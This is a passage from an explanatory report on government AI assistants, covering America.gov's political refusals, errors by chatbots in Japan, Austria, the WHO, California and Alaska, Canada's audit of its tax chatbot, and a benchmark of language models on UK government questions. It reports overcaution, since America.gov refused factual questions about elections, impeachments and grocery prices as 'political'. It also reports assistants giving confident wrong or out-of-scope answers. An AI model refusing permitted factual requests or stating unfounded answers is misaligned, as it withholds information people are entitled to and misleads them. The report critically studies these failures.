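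The wording of the question may also have mattered. An Axios journalist in Jacksonville, Florida, got different responses after asking who won the 2020 election and then what federal sources record about who won. That difference could have been due to chance, and a tester would have to send both versions many times in random order to find out. Wording cannot explain AFP's result, because AFP asked the same question on both days.

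These causes could easily have combined. A change of instructions on launch day seems likely, because the refusals spread to questions about impeachment and even grocery prices within hours. Chance, caching or a partial release could then explain why the refusals were so patchy. But even proof of a change would not show why it was made. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the results might come from a game of probability, or that guardrails could be making the output "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants". An engineer trying to keep a benefits service out of the news and an appointee trying to protect the president might write the same instruction. Telling these motives apart would require the request that led to the instruction.

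### A joke that looked like a fault

If someone types "play Minecraft", the America.gov assistant recites a bureaucratic version of the End Poem, in which the player becomes a "constituent". The original, by the Irish writer Julian Gough, appears when players finish Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. According to Stan, who cites TechCrunch, the assistant's version is an Easter egg, a joke that developers hide in software on purpose, although it looks like the output of a model operating far outside its scope.

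The poem is therefore not a false acceptance, since scope depends on what the operator intends, and it is a good reason to be careful about diagnosing a fault from one strange reply. It also suggests that the developers can attach a prepared response to a particular request, as they could for "Who won the 2020 election?" An official could approve the answer in advance, as with a scripted chatbot, and at least everyone who asked in those words would get the same reply.

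### Who decides what counts as political?

There is a reasonable case for an assistant that stays out of politics. People come to America.gov for help with benefits and documents, and they can find out elsewhere who won an election. One party can also use a government assistant's political answers against the other. On launch day Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot of the election answer and wrote, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." If Republican voters come to see the assistant as their opponents' tool, they may stop trusting what it tells them about Medicare. Officials who serve the public also usually avoid arguing about the president's speeches.

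This case is difficult because many politically charged questions have official answers. Federal bodies record and publish electoral votes, impeachments and consumer prices. Labelling such a record "political commentary" suggests that it is a matter of opinion, which favours one side on the 2020 election. Legum made the more practical complaint that the site was less useful after it refused the grocery question.

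The grocery question seems to me the hardest one for defenders of the refusals.

Almost every government statistic bears on some politician's claim. If controversy alone makes a question political, a president can take any subject out of the assistant's scope by disputing the figures.

Under a more workable rule, a government assistant would answer questions about matters of record, such as who won an election, whether the House impeached a president and what the price index shows. It would not judge whether a president deserved impeachment or deserves a vote. The inflation answer of 30 September followed this rule. It compared the claim of the "worst inflation ever" with the consumer price index, reported that the index did not support the claim, and offered no view of Biden. On the same day, the assistant refused to compare the claim of widespread election fraud with federal assessments,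 although the task was much the same.

Some cases would be awkward under any rule. Trump's felony convictions came from a New York state court, while his impeachments are in the records of Congress, so a federal assistant has a better excuse for leaving out the convictions.

It is also hard to say whether the refusals favoured Trump. The journalists mostly chose questions on which the record contradicts him, so they would have found refusals that protected him even if the assistant treated all politicians the same way. A fairer test would use paired questions, such as whether the House impeached Bill Clinton and whether it impeached Trump. If, over many attempts, the assistant answered one and refused the other, that would be good evidence of bias.

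For now, the people who write the assistant's instructions decide what is political, and they work for the president. Lotz was mainly concerned that models, instructions and guardrails the public cannot see now shape statements that carry the government's authority. The White House said in a statement to the press that updates would provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The statement did not address the refusals, and withholding a correct answer does not make a service more accurate. The return of the answers on 30 September may have been the kind of correction any new service needs. Even under federal rules on neutrality in AI, someone still has to decide whether an election result is politics. Publishing the assistant's own rule on this would at least let people argue about it and let testers check whether the assistant followed it.

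### Health answers and the agencies behind them

Politics can also enter the assistant's answers through its sources. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the assistant 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (September 2026), she reported that it got some things right and others wrong. She chose contested topics rather than a sample of what the public asks, so her results do not give a general error rate.

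Users of the site had been promised answers "only from official government sources", and on health those sources include agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On launch day Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and suggested that it might contradict officials who say a vaccine prevents infection. But an assistant that keeps to official pages repeats what the agencies have published, so its second opinion is not independent. An official who rewrites a page on vaccines can change the assistant's answer without touching the system prompt, and a groundedness check would pass both the old answer and the new one.

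### The plan for applications in 2027

Gebbia has said that the site will move "from answers to actions" in 2027. According to Lotz, the next version is due early that year and will let people complete forms, applications and renewals, such as enrolling in Medicare. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the executive order Trump signed at the launch requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. Stan adds that the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year but leaves out IRS tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The order also bars the site from creating "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.

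False refusals would do more harm in such a service. Someone who cannot get the 2020 result from America.gov can look it up elsewhere, but a crude political filter might turn away someone asking whether "Trump's new law" changes their Medicare premium shortly before an enrolment deadline. That question is about a benefit, even though it names a politician. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* found the launch version useful but expressed uncertainty about trusting where it was going, since the later services would require much more trust.

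In October, OPM launched a trial chatbot for data on the federal workforce and planned to integrate it with America.gov (FedScoop, *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data*, 2026). The same month, Google introduced a version of Gemini for government services at a summit where the GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, discussed America.gov. Google calls the product an "agentic solution", meaning software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions (Will, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'*, 2026).

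In November, Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's top IT official, called integration with Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, "one of the biggest things" in the second phase (FedScoop, *Next up for America.gov?*, 2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs was meanwhile working with the America.gov team on how AI tools interact with the department's website (Dille, *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration*, 2026). The executive order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell them how to connect their services.

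## What other failures of official assistants are on record?

The New York and Washington press covered the failures of MyCity and America.gov. Services in Japan, Austria, California and Alaska, and one at the World Health Organization, have made the same kinds of error but received far less coverage. Most of these errors reached the public, but a court and a small city decided their assistants were not good enough and held them back.

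### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

In 2023 the authorities in Osaka launched Dai-chan, a generative AI assistant meant to cheer up and inform lonely older residents. It appears as a cartoon Shiba Inu and replies in the local dialect. When a user asked about the World Expo that Osaka was due to host in 2025, Dai-chan wrongly answered that the event was cancelled. Japanese newspapers and broadcasters reported the mistake, according to AFP's *Error-prone AI chatbot dog leads Japan's elderly astray*.

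Unlike the Osaka error, which anyone in Osaka's government could have spotted at a glance, the gender bias that users reported in Austria's Berufsinfomat can't be seen in any single answer. The country's public employment service, the AMS, launched this careers assistant in January 2024. It combines ChatGPT's technology with the AMS's own information, which is otherwise spread across three databases, in German only, according to the OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025), a catalogue entry that Austria's contact point supplied. *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers* (Previdelli, 2024) reported that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, promised quick and fully automated guidance for people of all ages. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024) records users' complaints that the assistant recommended science courses to men and humanities courses to women, and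 says the complaints prompted efforts to correct the output.

The AMS assistant's gender bias shows only when a tester sends the same question twice and changes nothing but the gender. Suggesting a humanities degree to a woman is not false, and a groundedness check would presumably find the course in the database. Prietl (2024), writing in the journal of Switzerland's Federal Commission for Women's Issues, cites the assistant as an example of chatbots reproducing gender stereotypes. The AMS warns on its careers site that answers may be wrong, but the warning is little help against bias, because a woman who checks her answer still cannot see what the assistant would have told a man.

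The World Health Organization's chatbot, SARAH, gave an answer that was both wrong and outside its scope. The WHO introduced SARAH, a talking avatar, on 2 April 2024 to discuss topics such as mental health, tobacco and healthy eating in eight languages. It ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021. The WHO had programmed it to avoid topics outside the organisation's remit, including questions about specific drugs. Yet when someone asked whether US regulators had approved lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, SARAH said it was still in clinical trials. Nix (2024) pointed out in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* that the regulators had approved it in January 2023. Under the WHO's rule, SARAH should have declined to answer, which would also have prevented the error.

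SARAH also struggled with questions within its scope. When a user asked whether deaths from hepatitis were rising, it could not give details from a recent WHO report until the user told it to check the WHO's website. Reporters who tested it for hours often got contradictory answers to the same questions, according to Politico's *The WHO's broken bot* (2024). When Ramin Javan, a radiologist at George Washington University, asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, SARAH did not respond. This is less clearly a failure, since a global health body can hardly keep track of local clinics, but SARAH could have explained that to him.

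The WHO had warned on its site that responses from SARAH, a prototype, "may not always be accurate". The WHO's director of digital health, Alain Labrique, said such technology was no substitute for a health professional. The organisation also said it was checking whether updates reached SARAH late.

### A government page that sent its visitors to Grok

The National Design Studio, which later built America.gov, made RealFood.gov, the US government's site for its new dietary guidelines. In February 2026 the site had a question box with the line "Use Grok to get real answers about real food" but no assistant of its own. The box sent whatever visitors typed to grok.com, where the public version of Grok answered questions on any subject. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* gives one example in its title. Grok also answered a question about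 which part of the human body is the most nutritious to eat.

A White House official confirmed to reporters that the nutrition website directs users to the publicly available Grok, and called it "an approved government tool". The White House and the two departments responsible did not answer when asked what guardrails were in place, according to Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026). There is no sign that the government gave Grok a system prompt, a set of approved sources or a list of subjects for the site.

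The page promised answers about food, and officials promoted the feature as part of the government's own service. Both facts weigh against the objection that Grok therefore had no scope to leave and that visitors could see they had moved to a commercial site. Kyle Diamantas, who runs the food programme at the Food and Drug Administration, told the public that the feature would give parents and consumers "clear and concise answers at the click of a button". STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool* quotes both him and Alyssa Moran, a nutrition researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, who said such models needed a lot more testing before a government promoted them.

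Even Grok's sensible answers about food caused a problem, because visitors could take them as official advice. Mullin (2026), in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, compared Grok's advice with the government's guidelines and found contradictions. Grok's advice on protein may have been better than the guidelines, but a visitor who wanted to know what the government recommends got a recommendation it had not made, whereas America.gov's awkward answers came from federal records.

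After the reporters sent their questions, the site replaced Grok's name with "AI" but kept the link, which made it less clear to visitors whose product they would be using. Government Executive also found that Grok answered only a few questions before prompting people to sign up, and was sometimes unavailable because of "high demand". Grok's maker used conversations for training unless the user opted out, which required an account.

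### Refusals from a wildfire service

Cal Fire, California's wildfire agency, added an assistant called Ask CAL FIRE to its website in May 2025. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). The contractor, Citibot, had the assistant draw its answers from Cal Fire's website and another official site about preparing for fires. Carollo's *Cal Fire Rolled Out an AI Chatbot* reported that the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters tested the assistant over the following weeks and found that it could not give any information about evacuation orders. When CalMatters asked who issues such orders, the assistant sometimes correctly answered law enforcement and sometimes said it did not know.

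Like the later version of MyCity, the assistant was sensitive to wording. It listed supplies when asked "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" But when the question used "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit", it gave only a link or said it was not sure, although two of those terms appear on the preparedness site it was using. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies public agencies' chatbots at the University at Albany, said that people facing a fire will not stop to think about the best way to phrase a question.

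The assistant could also give outdated information. When asked whether the Ranch Fire was contained, it replied that the "latest" update, from 10 June, put containment at 50%. That figure was six days old, and containment was actually 85%. The error made the fire look worse than it was, but a fire can also grow a lot in six days.

Carollo writes that none of the replies was incorrect, but one seems to have been. The assistant said that Cal Fire had no job openings when the state's job site listed two. Presumably its two source sites showed no vacancies, and it answered as if that meant there were none, much as MyCity had done with the rules on cash.

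The same mistake would be far more dangerous with evacuations. Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that the public could reasonably expect answers about them. He said the assistant should reply that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident" when a fire had no evacuation orders. That is a good answer only if the assistant has a live and complete list of orders. Without one, it would give the same reassurance to people under an order, who would be safer with a refusal and a link to the authority that issues the orders.

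Sanchez and about four colleagues tested the assistant before launch with questions they expected from the public. After launch, they reviewed the questions people actually asked and improved the answers. In early May the assistant could not answer "What can you help me with?", but by mid-June it could. Sanchez asked the public to be patient.

### Two assistants held back by their operators

The Alaska Court System found errors in its assistant before the public could find them. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) helps people with probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's estate. Its limits are unusually strict. According to the court's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it covers only probate estates in Alaska, uses only the court's own web pages, and links to those pages in every answer. It will not give legal advice, predict case outcomes or review documents.

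The court developed AVA with LawDroid, a legal technology company, and court staff turned their guidance into question-and-answer pairs for the system. They then wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, put each one to AVA and checked the replies. *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a talk by the developers, reports that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles in these early tests. MyCity had made the same kind of error in its answer about tips. The Alaskan team responded by vetting all the material that AVA could refer to.

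This took a lot of work for one area of law. The team included the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three lawyers. According to *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025), a first project of this kind commonly takes about 30% of each member's time. The team had finished the first round of testing by spring 2025, but the court did not release AVA until January 2026. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, said "delays piled up" when introducing its interview with the team. The delay probably did the public little harm, since the web pages behind AVA were available throughout.

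The team has since cut its 91 test questions to a core set of 15 for routine checks. The shorter list is easy to rerun whenever something changes, but a perfect score on it is weaker evidence that the assistant is accurate. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask, an assistant that gets 18% of all questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 15 correctly. With 91 questions, an assistant with an error rate of just over 3% would have the same chance of a perfect score. The court also keeps transcripts of real conversations and says it may ask outside organisations to audit them and publish a report. Such an audit would be a much better test.

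Mitoyo, a Japanese city of about 59,000 people, planned a public trial of about six months for its assistant but ended it after five weeks. From 1 June 2023, residents could ask the system, which was based on ChatGPT, how to sort their rubbish into the city's 18 categories. The Matsuo Lab, an AI research group at the University of Tokyo, provided it free. That October, the head of the city's environmental hygiene division told visiting councillors from Sumida, in Tokyo, why the trial had ended. Their report, the Sumida City Assembly's *地域産業都市委員会行政調査報告書* (2023), records one of the franker accounts of a failed assistant by the person responsible for it.

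At first only about 60% of the answers were right. The division had forgotten to tell residents not to act on them, so staff had to publish a correction for every error, and in the early days they worked until around midnight. After a month of corrections the accuracy had not improved, and the staff were worn out. The division and the lab continued the work in private, using some 3,000 questions from the trial, and by October about 90% of the answers were right.

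The official still thought that was too low. The division gets five to ten telephone enquiries a day, and the official estimated that an assistant answering them would be wrong roughly every other day. If a resident puts out the wrong rubbish, the collectors leave it with a yellow card, and the division has to deal with the complaint. Somebody would also have to watch for errors, so the assistant could easily create more work than it saved. The official had told the mayor that a full launch would need accuracy close to 100%. Adams, by contrast, kept MyCity running while it misstated employment and housing law.

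One of Mitoyo's errors came from outside the approved sources. The city collects white food trays with its plastic waste, but the assistant told people to take them to a supermarket's recycling box. The division had asked for a system that used only the information it provided, and the official did not know where the assistant got this advice. Since the advice did no harm, the official was inclined to count such answers as correct in any second trial. That is sensible for a waste service, but it would raise the accuracy figure even if the assistant had not changed.

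### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

A single documented case can show that a kind of failure is possible under a given design. Cal Fire's assistant, for example, was unreliable even with only two official sites to draw on. The cases don't show how common such failures are, because the record includes only those that someone noticed and published.

Two large catalogues collect these reports, and both are easy to misread. The AI Incident Database generally accepts an incident only if someone has already reported it elsewhere. *Incident 1310*, its entry on the Canadian tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, rests on one news article about an audit. The entry is dated 12 December 2025, but Charlie has been answering the public since March 2020, so a chart of incidents by year would place the failure more than five years after the service began. The database also groups similar cases from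 the same system under the first report, so one entry may represent one bad answer or thousands.

The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write its summaries and to decide what counts as an incident. Its entry *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* treats harm as having already occurred because users received false information, although none of the reporting on MyCity identified anyone who was harmed. A count of harmful incidents from the monitor would therefore measure people's exposure to bad advice, which may be much more common than injury from it. The monitor's summary of the complaints about Berufsinfomat is also machine-written, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

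Failures also receive uneven attention. Journalists tested SARAH, Ask CAL FIRE and RealFood.gov because a famous organisation or politician had promoted them, and reported the results in English. A small town with no local newspaper and no auditor could run a worse assistant for years without anyone recording its failures. The account of Mitoyo's trial is in the Japanese-language minutes of another city's councillors, where few compilers of an international database would look.

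To measure a failure rate, someone has to sample ordinary conversations and judge every one. Miyoshi, a city in Hiroshima prefecture, did this in July 2026 with an AI telephone line for questions about rubbish. The line took 394 calls, and the city reviewed 191 of them for its report, *ごみ分別案内 Voice AI 実証実験結果報告書* (2026). Whether the month's results look good or disappointing depends on the measure.

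| Measure | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No unfounded statement, among calls the city could judge | 170 of 175 | 97.1% |
| Handled acceptably, among calls the city could judge | 128 of 172 | 74.4% |
| Right answer, among answers the city could judge | 93 of 130 | 71.5% |
| Right answer, among all reviewed calls | 93 of 191 | 48.7% |
| Completed without a member of staff | 79 of 191 | 41.4% |

The city published all of these figures except the 48.7%, which can be calculated from its counts. It warned that 71.5% was not a share of all the reviewed calls, because it had left out 61 of them. In 48 of those, the assistant lacked the information it needed, and in the other 13 there was no proper conversation or the city could not judge the answer for some other reason. The 128 calls handled acceptably include 39 in which the caller got neither an answer nor a transfer to staff, but the assistant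 dealt properly with being unable to help. Counting these calls as acceptable is a reasonable way to judge the assistant's behaviour, though the callers still did not find out what to do with their rubbish.

These figures cover only one month, and 72 of the 394 calls came on the first day, when some people were probably just trying out the line. The city did not survey callers and had no earlier records of staff time for comparison, so it declined to say whether the assistant had satisfied callers or saved work.

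## How often are official assistants wrong, and compared with what?

A chatbot's error rate means little unless we know how often the alternatives are wrong. In 2025, Canada's federal auditors tested the tax agency's chatbot, its phone agents and public AI tools on tax questions. Journalists and politicians have since drawn stronger conclusions than the results support.

### The Canadian test

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes a test of Charlie, the chatbot of the agency that collects Canada's taxes and pays benefits. The auditors asked Charlie and other public AI tools the same six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two accurately and the other tools answered five. Charlie was then a scripted chatbot, which Escoto, writing for the radio station CJME, contrasted with generative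 AI. The report covers the test in two paragraphs and does not include the questions, name the other tools or explain why several tools were given a single score.

They tested the phone staff much more thoroughly. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 calls and asked general questions, which an agent could answer without opening a taxpayer's account. They also listened to 153 of the agency's recordings of real calls, 51 from each area, which included both general questions and questions about callers' accounts.

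| Area | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The widely reported 17% accuracy rate covers only general questions about individual taxes that the auditors asked themselves. When real callers asked general questions in that area, agents were right half the time. Only about a fifth of calls are general, so that 50% probably comes from about ten calls and is unreliable. Most callers ask about their own accounts, such as the status of a benefit application, which an agent can look up. If four-fifths of individual tax calls are about the caller's own account, the rates from the recordings give an overall accuracy of about 84%.

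The agency's own figure is higher still. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) reports that its agents gave accurate information 92% of the time, as judged by staff who review more than 100,000 recordings a year. Much of the gap between 17% and 92% comes from the mix of questions. A chatbot with no access to accounts gets only general questions, so it is fairer to compare it with the agents' results on those.

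### What six questions can support

If the auditors had drawn their six questions at random from all tax questions, Charlie's two right answers would suggest that it could answer 33% of them correctly. But six questions are too few for a precise estimate. A chatbot that was right 60% of the time would still get two or fewer right in nearly one in five such tests, and one that was right only 15% of the time would get two or more right slightly more often than that.

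Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true share. The range is roughly 10% to 70% for two out of six, and 44% to 97% for five out of six. The two ranges overlap, so Charlie and the other tools might have been equally accurate. Overlap is only a rough guide, but a direct calculation also suggests this is possible. If both were right about half the time, a gap of at least three questions would occur by chance about one time in seven.

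The six questions were also not a random sample. Only two were about individual taxes. Karen Hogan, the auditor general, told a parliamentary committee that Charlie contained only general information on personal income tax and "had a hard time" with business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). A chatbot that answered both individual tax questions correctly and failed all the others would have matched Charlie's score of two out of six. The auditors do not say which two Charlie got right, so the score doesn't show whether its errors came from bad scripts or missing ones.

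Hogan also said that Charlie's 33% was "a little more accurate than reaching an agent" with a question about personal taxes, as CJME reported. Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy for taxpayers* (2025) reported that the chatbot was more likely than an agent to give an accurate response. That comparison uses Charlie's score across three areas but the agents' score in only their worst area. Charlie's test weighted the three areas equally, and on the same basis the agents averaged 42%, higher than Charlie's 33%.

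Six questions are too few to support either ranking. A test would need about 200 questions per service to have a good chance of distinguishing a service that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

### Charlie's replacement

In November 2025 the agency replaced the scripted Charlie with a generative version. Nardi (2025) reports in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that the agency's testing before release suggested about 90% of the new version's answers were accurate. The agency had for a time used a 70% accuracy threshold for the old version. The auditors put their six questions to the old version, although Nardi's headline calls the chatbot new and "wrong most of the time".

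The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) records that Charlie's source material was also growing. In October the agency told the committee that the generative chatbot would draw on over 18,000 web pages by early November, up from 6,000. That should fill some of the gaps Hogan described, but a test run on the smaller collection would not cover most of what the chatbot can now draw on. The agency gave its 90% figure without saying which version it had tested, how many questions it had used, or who had graded the answers.

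The agency has not said how accurate the chatbot has been in use. It told Parliament that it could not determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but a random sample would give a useful estimate. If reviewers graded 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 90% accurate, the true rate would probably be within two percentage points of that figure. Officials in Miyoshi graded 191 telephone calls for a rubbish service. The Government of Canada (2025) had experts evaluate 30% of the questions in trials of AI Answers, a separate federal assistant, and put its accuracy at 94% to 96.7%.

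Accuracy figures matter more as use grows. People asked the Canada Revenue Agency's generative chatbot more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026), which gives no measure of accuracy. If 10% of the answers were wrong, that would be about 66,000 wrong answers, or nearly a thousand a day.

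AllMind AI's *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, an undated automated summary of a press test, reports that the tax expert Joseph Devaney found one plainly wrong response in nine conversations. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the share without a plain error runs from about 57% to 98%, too wide to confirm the agency's 90%. The count of plain errors also excludes the incomplete answers and trouble with vague questions that the summary mentions.

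The United States has a similar gap. The inspector general who oversees the IRS found that the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance are unreliable, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether they work (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*).

### A benchmark with 22,000 questions

Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and several American institutions have built a much larger test, CitizenQuery-UK, with 22,066 questions about British government services and a reference answer for each. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used it to test eleven language models. The models had no search tool or official pages to read, so they answered from what they had learned in training. The scores therefore describe what people get from a model without those sources, not the error rate of GOV.UK Chat or any other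 official assistant.

To make the questions, the team copied 2,781 pages from GOV.UK. It then used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to write questions and answers from each page for imaginary people of various ages, incomes, levels of education and parts of the United Kingdom. The team used posts from Reddit and other forums to make the wording more like real people's. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 100 pairs, and the team adjusted its instructions in response.

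The grading was automatic too:

1. A small classifier picks out responses that decline to answer. These get no accuracy score.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each remaining answer into separate claims. It has already split the reference answer into facts in the same way.
3. Llama checks whether the facts in the reference answer support each claim.
4. A formula combines precision, the share of the model's claims that the reference supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, up to a maximum of 1.

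The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. If the reference has 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and the score is about 0.82.

The eleven models were four versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, two Llama models and one each from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families. The results for five of them show the spread when the models saw no example answers:

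| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined | Claims beyond the number of reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The difference between mean and median scores is the most useful result for a government. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.956, but its mean was only 0.810, so a minority of answers must have scored very badly. A user cannot tell which kind of answer they have received. Majithia and colleagues found the same pattern in all eleven models.

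The models almost never declined to answer. The classifier mistakes about one valid answer in 150 for a refusal, and only Kimi's refusal rate was clearly higher than that. Every question came from a page that answers it, so an assistant that could read the page should rarely decline. But these models were answering from memory, and they kept answering even when what they produced was wrong. The classifier may have missed some hesitant refusals, because it counted a response as a refusal only when it was at least 92.5% confident.

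The answers were also long. When the researchers showed the models three examples of the style they wanted, six models made fewer claims, but five of those six also scored lower. Asking a model to be brief does not ensure that it cuts the incorrect claims.

Claude 4.5 Haiku typically made about 17 more claims than its reference answer had facts. If the reference had 10 facts, a score of 0.923 would require them to support at least 23 of the model's 27 claims. Single facts may have supported several claims each, or the small model that graded the answers may have been too lenient. The researchers compared samples of the automatic grading with human judgments and found only minor disagreement, but the scores are still safer for comparing models than for estimating how often each one is wrong.

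The paper appeared in February 2026 and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current models. The reference answers also go out of date, and once a benefit rate changes, the benchmark will penalise a model that gives the new rate. The team plans regular updates to deal with this.

### What "accurate" leaves out

An accurate answer can still leave out something important. On the auditors' calls about benefits, agents were accurate 56% of the time but complete only 33% of the time. A caller might hear the right eligibility rule but not the deadline. The CitizenQuery formula can fail to penalize such omissions, because recall is based on the number of supported claims, not on how many different facts they cover. Ten correct claims about only two of ten reference facts would get a perfect recall score.

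An accuracy percentage also gives every question the same weight. In 2024, Charlie received nearly 180,000 messages that the agency classed as "chit chat", and between February and April 2025 it received over 430,000 questions about electronic services, such as online accounts. An assistant that answered 900 questions about passwords and opening hours correctly and 100 questions about tax credits incorrectly would be 90% accurate, even though everyone who asked about tax credits got a wrong answer. Cohn (2026) points out in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that such errors could lead people to file incorrect returns.

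Results depend on who does the grading. The auditors checked 51 of the CRA's internal evaluations of its agents. The agency's evaluators had rated every sampled business tax call accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate but found that only 50% were complete. One evaluator had passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. New York's technology office had reported accuracy above 95% for MyCity, but the city's auditors reached a lower figure from the same records. Such gaps can arise without dishonesty, because people who build or run a service know what it is meant to do and tend to test whether it does that.

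They also tend to write tidy questions. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* advises people to use complete sentences, keep to one topic, avoid slang and ask "When are individual taxes due?" instead of "When are taxes due?" People who need that advice are unlikely to have read it, so a test made up of questions like the recommended one would overstate how well the chatbot serves them. CitizenQuery's forum-style wording is an improvement, but its questions are written from official pages, so they all have official answers. The benchmark therefore cannot show what a model does when the guidance doesn't cover a question, which is probably when MyCity invented permissions for employers and landlords.

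### The case for a faulty assistant

Even so, an assistant with a mediocre record may be better than what people would otherwise have. In the year to March 2025, the CRA received 32.2 million calls and its agents answered 10.4 million. It sent 8.6 million to automated menus without offering an agent, and callers who reached an agent waited 31 minutes on average. Agents answered about 31% of calls about individual taxes. If they answered 17% of general questions accurately, a call with such a question had about a 5% chance of getting an accurate answer, and a chatbot would not need to be very good to do better. This is a rough estimate, since some callers wanted only the automated service and many called more than once.

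Paul Craig, who built a free tax chatbot called TaxGPT, made this argument to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. He said people have "a lot of bad options", including waiting on hold for a long time or paying a lot for good advice. Canada's Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, who handles complaints about the tax agency's service, also thinks the agency could make better use of AI chatbots, provided that people still make the decisions on taxpayers' accounts, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026). Charlie was also inexpensive per question, at about a dollar each, since it cost over $18 million and took over 18 million questions.

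The phone line, which is the alternative to the chatbot, has improved since the audit. The agency added about 1,250 agents in autumn 2025, and its contact centres answered over 75% of the people who called in the 2026 filing season. This figure is not directly comparable with the audit's, which counted calls rather than people.

A confident wrong answer can also be worse than no answer, which the argument treats as the worst outcome. Someone who believes a wrong answer stops looking and files their tax return, while someone who cannot get through knows the question is still open and may look it up, ask a friend or try again.

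A faulty script can mislead more people than one agent who misunderstands a rule, because it misleads everyone whose question triggers it. Generative assistants' answers vary more, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked MyCity about housing vouchers, all ten got the same wrong answer. Human agents can also repeat one another's errors, because they share training and reference material. Hogan blamed the agents' poor answers on a lack of tools and too little emphasis on accuracy, problems that can lead thousands of agents into the same mistake.

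Errors are easier to correct in software, at least for future users. The agency can change a page or script overnight, whereas its human agents received under 30 minutes of coaching and feedback a year from its quality reviews. Neither channel does much to help people who have already received bad information. The auditors found that when the agency's evaluators caught an agent's error, nobody contacted the caller to correct it. Chatbot users are even harder to reach because the agency asks them not to give their names.

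A written answer on a government page may also persuade someone who would have doubted a hesitant clerk on the phone. But the user can keep it and show it to an accountant, who may spot the mistake. The agency tells people to use the chatbot's information "at your own risk", and a tax lawyer told CJME that callers misled by the agency's phone agents have no legal recourse either.

In a complicated case, the most important thing an agent can do is ask a question back. No one can answer "Do I have to report this?" without knowing what "this" is. The CRA lets people who are signed in to an account ask for a live agent if the chatbot doesn't help, and the agent receives a summary of the conversation. But these agents cannot discuss business income, rental income, capital gains or estates, so anyone with a question about those still has to phone.

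## Why do official sources and instructions fail to keep answers in scope?

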